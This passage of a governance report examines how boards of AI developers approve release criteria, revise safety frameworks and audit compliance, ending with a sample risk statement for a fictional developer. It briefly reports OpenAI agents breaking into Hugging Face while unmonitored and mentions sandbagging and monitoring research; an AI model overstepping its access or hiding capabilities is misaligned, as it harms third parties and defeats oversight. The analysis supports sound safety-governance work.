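When the coalition wrote its review, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has since appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who has evaluated advanced models for the US government. He joined the committee and will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

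The framework and the agreement with California are hard to reconcile because the framework gives the chief executive the final decision and the agreement gives the committee a right of approval. OpenAI can settle this when it next revises the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### How close these arrangements come to a bank's

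Google DeepMind and Microsoft leave release decisions to people inside the company. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a model that has reached one of the framework's capability thresholds can become generally available only after an internal governance body finds its safety case adequate. The framework names councils within Google and Google DeepMind and assigns no part of the decision to Alphabet's directors. Microsoft's framework from the same month gives the final decision to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates.

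| Developer | Who decides on a release | When the board or its committee must act | Special powers to stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | To change the policy, or to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | None in the policy beyond those votes |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Unclear, because the contract on the committee's approval right is unpublished | The committee may halt a release that meets the thresholds, and the board may reverse a decision |
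| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | No release-specific duty in the framework | None in the framework |
| Microsoft | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | No release-specific duty in the framework | None in the framework |

A board can always overrule its executives under its general powers and, as a last resort, replace them. The last column covers only powers that a company has written down for releases.

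Anthropic's arrangement looks most like a bank's, in which the board approves the limits and management acts within them, except that Anthropic's policy sets no maximum level of risk. The directors approve the policy, and the chief executive and the officer apply it, deciding whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. The equivalent at Wexcombe would be for the directors to approve the format of the lending report and leave the $500 million limit to the chief executive. Before October 2024, Anthropic was closer to the banking model because it still planned for the board to approve its tests in advance.

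OpenAI's committee has a stronger power to intervene, but under the framework the chief executive decides how much risk is acceptable. The plan OpenAI announced in September 2024 would have come closest to a bank's arrangement. The committee would have approved the success criteria, executives would have applied them, and the committee could still have delayed a launch if it had concerns. A board with no existing arrangement could adopt that plan unchanged.

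### Which releases go to the board

A board that delegates release decisions must first define a release. OpenAI's framework has a usable list, which covers every frontier model the company plans to offer externally, any agent that substantially extends what its systems can do (even if only staff use it), and smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. It also covers significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it or publishing its weights. The computer-use tool that Google added to Gemini 3.5 Flash in June could have counted as a release under this last category.

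The board can then sort releases by what is new about them. The following division is one possibility.

| Who approves | Which releases |
| --- | --- |
| Management, which lists them in its next report to the board | The model meets every criterion, reaches no new capability threshold, and has the same safeguards and kinds of user as an earlier model |
| A board committee, by vote | The model is the first to reach a threshold for which the board has already approved safeguards, or management wants to give more people access to a restricted model, or the head of safety and the chief executive disagree |
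| The full board, by vote | The board has approved no safeguards for the model's level, or management wants an exception to a criterion, or the company plans to publish the weights of a model above a threshold |

Most of Google's releases in 2026, such as speech and music models, would probably stay in the first row. The committee's workload would depend mainly on how often models reach new thresholds. The full board should decide whether to publish weights because the company can't reverse publication.

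The disagreement rule resembles the American bank guideline that requires the risk function to tell the board when it and the chief executive assess a material risk differently. At an AI developer, the rule should apply before launch. It would protect the head of safety, who could take a disagreement to directors without having to accuse anyone of breaking the policy.

The committee needs members who don't run the business. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sat on its first safety committee, so he was helping to advise the board on the company's own plans. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the president are both directors, so a vote of the full board would include people who had already made or supported the decision. The criteria can require approval by a majority of the directors who are not employees.

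### Unclear criteria and unanswered messages

Even a carefully written criterion will sometimes be unclear at launch. Anthropic's policy assigns "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to the Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model. It also reviews the evidence on thresholds, but the chief executive can act without the group. In each company, someone who can approve a release also strongly influences how the text is interpreted.

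Management could instead be free to interpret a criterion more strictly than its wording requires, while any reading that makes a release easier would go to the committee. Suppose the criteria forbid releasing a model that can break into "many" well-protected systems, and the model has broken into three. The head of safety may treat three as "many" and apply the stronger safeguards that afternoon. If the chief executive thinks three is too few, the committee decides and records its answer for the next person who has to apply the word.

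The committee should also have to answer when others ask whether a model has crossed a threshold. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that on "a plain reading" the models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this, but said it was conducting a review overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. A company need not debate its thresholds with every critic during an emergency, but its directors should know within days whether management thinks a model has crossed one.

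Another gap appears when management writes to the directors about a launch and nobody replies. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, and under Delaware law a board acts by voting at a meeting or by the written consent of every director, so directors who don't reply haven't approved the launch. A company can still let management release the model unless the committee objects within, say, five days. Management then makes the decision, and the directors' silence means only that they didn't veto it.

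The difference between requiring a vote and allowing a veto matters when communication with members breaks down. If the papers arrive late on a Friday and two members are travelling, a release that needs a vote will wait, but under a veto period it will go ahead unless someone objects. A model can therefore be released while members are still undecided. That is reasonable for routine launches, but any release in the second or third row of the table should require explicit approval.

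### Whether the board should sign off on the most capable models

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI suggested in 2026 that Anthropic could commit to "board sign-off before deploying models above a certain capability level". They thought such commitments would burden the company relatively little and make it meaningfully more accountable. They were concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. A board vote would involve people who don't manage the launch, though the judgement still wouldn't be independent of the company.

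How much of the board's time this takes depends on the risk level at which it must vote. Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, nearly three years after the company first defined such a level. A board that voted only on Critical models would have voted once in that time. If it had chosen OpenAI's High level, which many more models reach, it would have had to vote on routine launches.

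Sign-off can also improve a decision before anyone votes, because staff who know directors will question them have a reason to find the weak points in their evidence first. Kolter's testimony gives this some support, since the committee's requests for information held up more launches than its formal requests for delay did.

One objection is that most directors lack the expertise. They would read a summary by the same staff who advised the chief executive and have little basis for disagreeing. Appointing specialists, as OpenAI has done with Kolter and Christiano, helps, but two part-time experts can't examine every test. A committee with this job needs at least one adviser who reports to it alone, and a budget for outside testing.

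Review by a board committee need not delay a release much, because a small committee can meet within two or three days and the decision on Astra took almost four weeks. Waiting can still do harm, for example when attackers are already exploiting a flaw that the new model could help to fix. The board can authorize management in advance to give a few vetted defenders access while the committee considers the wider release.

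The objection that sign-off blurs responsibility is harder to answer. If directors approve a model that later contributes to a disaster, the chief executive can point to their vote, and directors can reply that they relied on the chief executive's advice. The board would also have to investigate its own decision. Portilla made a related complaint on behalf of the banks in 2013.

The board can limit this problem by separating the two decisions. The chief executive and the head of safety would first sign a statement that the model meets the criteria and that they recommend its release. Directors could then refuse the release, but they could not approve a model that either officer had declined to recommend. Their vote would add to the officers' review without replacing it, and the signed statement would record who had vouched for the evidence.

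With that safeguard, board sign-off seems worthwhile for models at a level the company has never released. Once the board sees how the safeguards work at that level, it can add what it learned to the criteria and let management approve later models at that level.

### Why approving criteria does not end the board's duty

Delaware courts expect directors to keep overseeing a task after they delegate it. The leading case, *Caremark* (1996), concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system to inform them whether the company is obeying the law. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that directors can be liable if they set up no such system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

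*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied this duty to a company's central safety risk. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the shareholder's complaint, the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety, and did not require managers to report problems. Managers had received warnings that never reached the directors. Blue Bell replied that it had safety manuals and government inspections, and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that this did not justify dismissing the case, because the board itself had made no effort to monitor food safety, the most important risk for a food company.

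The manuals are that case's closest equivalent to release criteria. An AI developer's directors could approve excellent criteria and still be in the same position as Blue Bell's directors if nobody had to tell them how management was applying the criteria.

Shareholders rarely win these cases because they have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement. Courts are also reluctant to treat a bad business risk as a failure of oversight. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have spotted the danger in the bank's subprime mortgage investments. A director might therefore argue that releasing a powerful model is an ordinary business risk. That argument is weaker when the law requires the company to follow its own safety framework, because breaking the framework then also breaks the law.

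### What regulators ask about internal responsibility

California's law on frontier AI creates that kind of obligation. Large developers must publish a framework describing their internal governance and how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, and they can face penalties for failing to follow it. They must also let employees report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. The law doesn't specify who inside the company must approve a release.

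New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require a vote by directors either. The bill lawmakers first passed would have required developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance. Lawmakers later reworked it to follow California's approach, which is based on a published framework.

The European Union's code of practice is more specific about roles. Under it, companies should assign oversight of serious risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body. Executives must be responsible for managing those risks. Another senior manager, such as a chief risk officer, should support and monitor that work without also being in charge of research or product development. Someone should also give the overseeing body assurance that the whole process works. This division of duties is close to a bank's, except that the code does not expressly require the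 board to set the acceptable level of risk.

A group of companies has to decide which of its boards is responsible for oversight. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules, OpenAI makes one subsidiary responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for complying in the EU. The Irish company's directors oversee serious risks for the EU. Material changes to the framework go to those directors and to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which does not clearly require either body to approve the changes.

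OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for detail on who decides about releases. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI risks Californian penalties if it breaks the Frontier Governance Framework, which the coalition considers narrower and weaker than the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's most detailed rules on who may approve a release are therefore in the Preparedness Framework, which is probably harder to enforce. A board that wants its decision rights to have legal force should put them in the framework that the company files under the law.

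## Changing the criteria and checking that they are followed

Approved criteria restrict managers only if managers can't easily rewrite them and someone else checks whether the company has followed them. Developers often rewrite their safety frameworks. Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had revised the replacement four times by 8 July. The table below draws on Anthropic's change log and, for version 3.0, GovAI's published comparison.

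| Version | Changes to thresholds | Changes to procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0, 24 February | One threshold for automated AI research replaces two. Chemical and biological weapons split into known and novel types. Sabotage by AI systems is new, and nuclear and radiological weapons drop out. | The implied commitment to pause goes. Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, come in. |
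| 3.1, 2 April | New definition for automated research | New rules on internal feedback, and a statement that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2, 29 April | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews, must approve the reviewers, and gets regular briefings |
| 3.3, 26 May | New definition for novel weapons | New rules on analysing single models between Risk Reports |
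| 3.4, 8 July | Another new definition for automated research | Fewer staff must receive unredacted Risk Reports, and reports may describe the position up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted something. |

Version 3.0 removed the threshold about an entry-level researcher's work, which Anthropic seemed closest to reaching. Two weeks earlier, the company had admitted that this threshold was hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6. According to GovAI, the replacement matches the higher of the two old thresholds. Removing the lower one also ended the company's duty to write a case on misalignment. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry write a similar case at the higher threshold, but doesn't commit to writing one itself. The finding on Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have caused the rewrite, since a rewrite this large probably began well before it. Directors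 voting on the rewrite still needed to know which models the company would treat differently under the new version.

The next redefinition, in version 3.1, looked smaller. The February wording, about compressing two years of AI progress into one, could have meant that AI doubled the pace at which models improve, or only that it doubled researchers' productivity. The new version specified the former. Anthropic described the update on its website as minor, with no significant change to the substance, but it acknowledges "some substantive changes" to this threshold in the policy's change log. A director who has only a summary of a revision may not learn that a threshold has changed.

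Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold so that AI progress must double from its normal pace, rather than from the pace it would have without AI tools. Suppose AI normally advances by one unit a year, a chip shortage would cut that to half a unit, and AI tools bring it back to one. The tools have doubled the pace compared with a world without them, but this would not meet the threshold, which requires two units a year. Anthropic chose this because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace gives less reason to expect that.

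In an older revision, version 2.1 of 31 March 2025, Anthropic quietly dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Seven weeks later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model with ASL-3 safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), an article by a freelance journalist, criticised the change and noted that the company's version-history page did not highlight it. Readers had to open a marked-up copy of the policy to find it. Anthropic explained that it made the change because thresholds do not fall neatly into levels. That may be right, but a notice of changes should list removals as prominently as additions.

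### Why Anthropic dropped the implied pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that wording.

Anthropic's main reason is competition. If one developer stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. Another reason, GovAI reports, is that the old policy discouraged the company from honestly declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

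That incentive would affect any standing criterion, because the more serious a finding's consequences are, the more managers will want to avoid making it. One remedy is to remove the consequences. A board could also keep the pause but assign the finding to people who don't run the launch, who would have less reason to be dishonest about it.

Williams and Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, disliked the change at first. They thought a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and could have pushed others to act, while a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would not have that effect. They became more positive, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They compare three options for a company that can't implement its promised safeguards in time: pause and fall behind, use an exception in its policy and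 argue that it adds little risk to what competitors already pose, or drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the last option, and note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke a promise, and that some now consider any developer's safety commitments worthless. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another objects that people based career choices on it. A defender of the change replies that hardly anyone has specified who promised what.

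Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise it and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding. The critics reply that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

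Both sides describe the document correctly, and a director should take the critics' point seriously even if the rewrite was wise. Anthropic's board must approve each revision, but there were five versions in less than five months, so a vote alone evidently doesn't make a policy hard to change.

### What OpenAI has changed and what it has promised

OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework less often and taken longer over a promised rewrite. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the April 2025 changes were the first since December 2023. OpenAI stopped distinguishing low from medium risk and added research categories, such as a model's ability to hide what it can do. According to OpenAI's change log, the company also moved persuasion out of the framework and prioritised continuous testing over safety drills.

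Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but after the revision would consider releasing one with "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar. Safety experts disagreed about the revision, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra, OpenAI announced another revision of its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called it a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI used the milder word "evolve" and gave no date. It wants the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as at release, and it intends to involve outside organisations.

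In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached the Critical level. When it placed Astra at that level on 1 September 2026, OpenAI still referred to the April 2025 framework, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI had not promised to make the update, and it did publish a good deal about Astra's safeguards. But a board that wants the rules updated first has to make the update a condition of release.

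OpenAI has since published two descriptions of its practice. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Two days later, *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections at each stage, from isolated research environments to defences against misuse after release. The April 2025 framework still applied in early December.

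### Relaxing the rules when competitors do

OpenAI and Anthropic both make some of their commitments depend on what other developers do. The clauses work in opposite directions.

| | OpenAI since April 2025 | Anthropic from October 2024 to February 2026 | Anthropic since February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Full safeguards | Full safeguards | A smaller set of commitments |
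| What can change it | Another developer has a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards | Another developer has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | All relevant competitors can strongly argue that they have contained catastrophic risk, or Anthropic has a clear lead |
| What follows | OpenAI may reduce its safeguards | Anthropic might reduce its safeguards | Anthropic delays until it matches those competitors, or until it has contained the risk or lost its lead |

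The starting point matters most when a company doesn't know what its competitors are doing. OpenAI has to "rigorously confirm" that a competitor is less careful before it relaxes its safeguards, so they stay in place while it is unsure. Anthropic must delay only if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful, so it can proceed if it is unsure or if even one of them is careless. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its clauses apply.

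Anthropic's exception has also become broader. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version required only that a competitor be on track to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. If Anthropic used the exception, it was to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

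One newer clause encourages companies to improve their protections. If a competitor has a much more effective protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so. Williams and Freund would like other developers to adopt the same clause.

A board that wants a competitor clause should follow OpenAI's structure, in which the company has to prove that relaxing the criteria is justified. The board should judge that proof itself, because managers who feel they are falling behind competitors will find it persuasive.

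### Whether new knowledge explains the revisions

Developers answer criticism of their revisions by pointing out that nobody knew in 2023 what a good safety framework would look like. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one defender argues that a completely new kind of risk management should be expected to change dramatically. Some of the record supports this. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could survive and copy itself without human help. By October 2024, Anthropic had concluded that this ability, at the level first described, did not require those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further tests.

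Other revisions are harder to classify. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of the rules. For three of them, the remedy included changing the rules:

- Staff had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic clarified how to count the interval and extended it to six months.
- They had replaced the tests of autonomy named in the policy without updating the text. The new policy removed the ambiguity about whether they had to.
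- In one area, the tests weren't designed to show that a model was far enough below the threshold to allow for a sixfold scale-up. The new policy dropped the fixed figure.

Each change has a reasonable explanation, and Anthropic judged that none of the shortfalls had created more than minimal risk. For example, teams that rush to meet a deadline may produce worse tests. But when a company responds to a breach by relaxing the rule, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or has only stopped the breach from being counted, as JPMorgan did with its value-at-risk model.

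Directors can ask what the company has learned about the danger since they approved the rule, and whether managers would propose the same change if no model were close to the threshold. The change to the self-copying threshold passes this test because Anthropic had reconsidered how dangerous the ability was. Dropping the implied pause fails it because the argument for doing so was about competitors, and about what Anthropic thought might happen, not what it had observed. That decision could still be right, but the minutes should record it as the board's choice to accept more risk for a strategic reason.

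### Rules that make a revision visible

A board can allow its criteria to be revised and still make it hard to relax them unnoticed. It can start by giving every criterion, not only the tests, a six-month expiry date. If directors haven't renewed the criteria by then, management can no longer release models on its own authority and must bring each one to the board. This gives managers a strong reason to propose replacements for outdated tests on time. OpenAI's yearly review of its framework has no such consequence, and outsiders can't tell whether the company reviewed the framework in spring 2026 and chose not to change it.

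Expiry dates also give managers a regular opportunity to ask for looser criteria. The board can counter this by renewing each criterion at its existing strictness unless directors vote separately to relax it.

The board should also forbid managers to relax a criterion while a release depends on it. At a company that launches models every few weeks, this ban could always be in force. Anthropic redefined its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, 14 days before it launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nothing shows that the launch prompted the change. If Anthropic's launches were evenly spaced at its recent pace, a revision made on a random date would have about a two in three chance of falling in the 14 days before a launch.

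A better rule is to judge each model by the criteria in force when its final tests begin. A looser criterion applies only to models whose final tests begin after the board approves it, but a stricter one applies at once. If a test proves faulty partway through, or attackers are already using a flaw that the new model could fix, managers can ask for an exception. An exception allows one model's release without changing the criterion for later models, whereas a hurried revision would stay in force after the emergency had passed.

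Board approval has to cover tests as well as thresholds. Anthropic's directors vote on the wording of a threshold but not on the tests used to check whether a model has reached it, so staff can make the threshold easier or harder to reach without a vote. Directors should approve any change that could reverse a test result, such as a new cut-off or a longer time limit, but they don't need to approve every correction to a test question.

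To judge a new version of a test, directors need to see how earlier models score on both the old and new versions. In a hypothetical example, a model needs stronger safeguards if it scores above 50% on the old version.

| Earlier model | Old test | New test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 10% |
| B | 35% | 22% |
| C | 48% | 31% |
| D | 55% | 44% |
| E | 70% | 60% |

On the old test, models D and E need stronger safeguards. A cut-off of 40% on the new test would give the same result for all five models. If managers keep the old cut-off of 50%, model D no longer needs the safeguards, although the model hasn't changed. The new test is harder, so keeping the same cut-off relaxes the criterion. Staff should compare the two tests before every recent model scores close to 100% on the old one, because the comparison works only while the old test still distinguishes between models.

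Finally, each proposal should come with a marked-up text and a list of every change, labelled as stricter, looser or neutral. The list should name any existing model that the company would treat differently under the new text. Anthropic already publishes each new version on or before the day it takes effect and logs the differences, which is more than many companies do. Labels like these would have made it much harder to overlook the commitment that was removed in March 2025.

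### What each kind of check would find

Staff can fail to follow the criteria even when nobody has changed them. Suppose they run a safety test ten times, the model fails nine times, and they report only the pass to the board. The usual checks differ in how likely they are to find the missing failures.

| Check | What it can find | Would it find the nine failures? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports to the board | Problems that managers know about and choose to report | No |
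| Internal audit | Differences between reports and the records behind them | Yes, if auditors compare the report with the computer logs |
| Outside review of procedure | Late reports and missing approvals | Only if the procedure requires a record of every test |
| Outside review of a risk report | Weak reasoning and unjustified redactions | Only if the reviewers ask for the records |
| Staff reporting | Anything an employee has seen and is willing to report | Yes, if someone who ran the tests comes forward |

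Anthropic's policy includes a version of all five. In Risk Reports, the company must describe notable departures from the safeguards it described last time, safety goals it missed, and decisions to use powerful models internally between reports. The board also receives quarterly updates on staff reports of possible violations, including reports that turned out to be unfounded. Anthropic publishes redacted Risk Reports, but the policy doesn't require it to publish the quarterly updates.

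Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy, but it doesn't specify who conducts them or whether the reviewers report to the directors, as a bank's internal auditors do. The review of Anthropic's first year, which disclosed a test that was three days late, shows that a company can find and publish its own minor breaches, but it is weaker evidence that staff would publish a serious one. An AI developer's board should appoint the auditors itself and give them access to the test logs.

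About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside organisation to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could report that a Risk Report came out seven months after the previous one, when the limit is six, but would not examine whether the Risk Report's conclusion was correct. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result of the review.

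Outside reviewers of a Risk Report do assess its reasoning. They receive a nearly unredacted copy and write a public assessment of the evidence, the conclusions and the redactions. They and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation shouldn't depend on AI companies for its survival. These reviews can make disagreements public. In its August 2026 review, METR found that the public version of a report understated how much AI was speeding up research.

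The timing of the review limits what a reviewer can prevent. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board, and asks for public comments 30 days later. By then the company may have launched one or two more models. It hopes reviewers will eventually finish before the board sees the report, and may require this later.

An outside review is compulsory only if the Trust requests one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, but this doesn't clearly satisfy the second condition because the company was relying on future models. The Trust can settle the question by requesting a review.

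METR has also assessed several developers together. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and confidential information on how the company used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, independently of launches, so it can examine systems that a review of released models would miss. The companies approved which confidential facts METR could publish, so the public report may omit findings METR considered important. The four organisations in OpenAI's pilot will work on site, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes, conversations with employees and publication.

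Staff can report problems that never appear in a document. Anthropic employees can report a suspected violation anonymously to their choice of several recipients, including an executive who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about the officer can go to a director. If the company confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, but it can choose whether to tell the public. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns and promises to investigate, but its framework doesn't require anyone to tell directors about confirmed violations.

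Since version 3.4, Anthropic must share the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with ordinary clearance received it. The company wants to limit the spread of the most sensitive details as its staff grows. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it leaves fewer employees able to notice and report anything the Risk Report omits.

Even a perfect compliance check shows only whether a company followed its rules. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and an auditor could have confirmed that it was following that plan. Directors should therefore ask auditors and outside reviewers to report dangers that the criteria don't cover,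 as well as breaches.

### A dispute about who does the testing

A company can also weaken the team that applies its criteria, which makes the criteria less effective even if their wording stays the same. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, OpenAI divided this work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, as part of streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

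OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson told Constantin's publication the next day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The publication acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before running the story. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

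In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks, but the accounts differ on whether a team still exists around them. Outsiders can't settle that. The arrangement could work well, since a specialist in biology may judge biological tests better than a generalist. The danger is that nobody examines how the risks combine, or that a specialist inside a product team answers to someone who wants the product to launch. OpenAI says that all the leaders report to the head of safety, which partly addresses the second concern.

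To avoid learning about such a change from the press, a board can name in its criteria the position responsible for each test and for the overall assessment. The criteria can also require the board's approval before management moves that responsibility, substantially cuts the responsible team's budget, or changes whom the team's leader reports to.

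## A sample statement for an AI developer, applied to three releases

Tollmere, a fictional AI developer, makes a release every two weeks, and its board meets every thirteen weeks, so six or seven releases fall between meetings. The company runs its models on its own servers and does not publish their weights. The seven clauses below illustrate what its board might approve. The numbers are invented, and a real board should not take any of them as a safe level.

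A drafter can start from published templates. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a full framework for a hypothetical developer that any company may copy, but METR warns that it doesn't believe the text reduces risk to acceptable levels. A company whose models are well behind the best can use METR's shorter *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which begins with cheap preliminary tests.

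Outside AI, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Guidelines on Risk Appetite Statements* (2025) gives United Nations agencies an outline with a preamble, definitions, an explanation of the structure, rules for using the statement, and the limits. It notes that organisations often keep the numbers in separate documents because they adjust the numbers more often than the rest of the statement. Tollmere's board keeps them in the statement so that any change requires a vote.

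### The seven clauses

> 1. Tollmere accepts an average of at most 0.004 severe events a year, or one every 250 years, from all its released models combined. A severe event is a biological attack or cyberattack that kills more than 100 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and that would probably have failed with the tools available on 1 January 2024. The head of safety recalculates the expected number every quarter.

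This clause states how bad an event the board means and how often it would accept one. The board assumes that people make 20 serious attempts a year at each kind of attack using Tollmere's models, that at most 1% of attempts get past the safeguards, and that the models then raise the chance of success by 1 percentage point. For each kind of attack, that gives 20 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.002 events a year. A sample sentence in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* is much looser. It allows a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure and doesn't specify how much damage.

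Nobody can observe a rate of one event in 250 years, so a manager could defend almost any release by adjusting an assumption. Clause 1 alone therefore never justifies a release. The head of safety may update the assumed number of attempts based on what staff have detected, but changing the other two assumptions requires a board vote.

> 2. Management may release a model only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for each score is below the limit. Staff run both tests with the filters switched off.

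| | Biological misuse | Cyberattack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | 400 unpublished questions about laboratory procedures that went wrong | 100 simulated company networks, with 300 more in reserve |
| What counts as a success | A correct answer or a refusal | Control of the whole network within 48 hours, in any of five attempts |
| Warning level | 40% | 20% |
| Limit | 50% | 30% |

Clause 1 assumes that a model adds 1 percentage point to an attacker's chances. The board accepts this assumption for models below the limits, but not for more capable models, which may add more.

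Wexcombe only required a desk to report passing its warning level, but Tollmere also changes the terms of release when a model passes one. The idea comes from Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable outcomes. A model past a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and a model past a red line cannot be released yet.

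*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies similar zones to models that anyone can download. For those models, the controlled stage has to come before publication. The framework's example is GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group of users, and finally to the public as downloadable weights.

METR measures cyber ability in hours of expert work. A model reaches the first tier if it can solve challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, and the second if it can solve 40-hour challenges, with a 50% success rate required for both. Directors can picture hours of work more easily than a score on simulated networks, but someone has to find the experts and time them.

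Managers who want a low score could get one by testing the model weakly, so the table fixes the time and the number of attempts, and counts refusals as correct answers.

> 3. Before a release, the head of safety must have:
>
> - both scores for the exact version that customers will use
> - a record of every test run staff started, including abandoned runs
> - an outside laboratory's report that its testers failed to get past the safeguards in 300 campaigns for each danger
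> - an outside auditor's finding, less than a year old, that the weights are safe from most thieves
> - for a new model, a report on 80 hours of open-ended testing by people looking for dangers that clause 2 leaves out
>
> If a confidence interval crosses the cyber limit, staff may extend the test once, using the whole reserve and counting every result. They may not start again.

If 300 campaigns all fail, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% would succeed, which is the figure in clause 1. Under METR's template, testers would instead spend thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards in general. That would catch the worst kind of failure but doesn't produce a rate, so a board should require both tests if it has the resources.

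This is a lot of evidence to gather for a company that releases something every two weeks. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a developer can do most of the work before the final model exists, including studying how harm could happen and setting thresholds. Only the measurements and open-ended testing have to wait for the final model.

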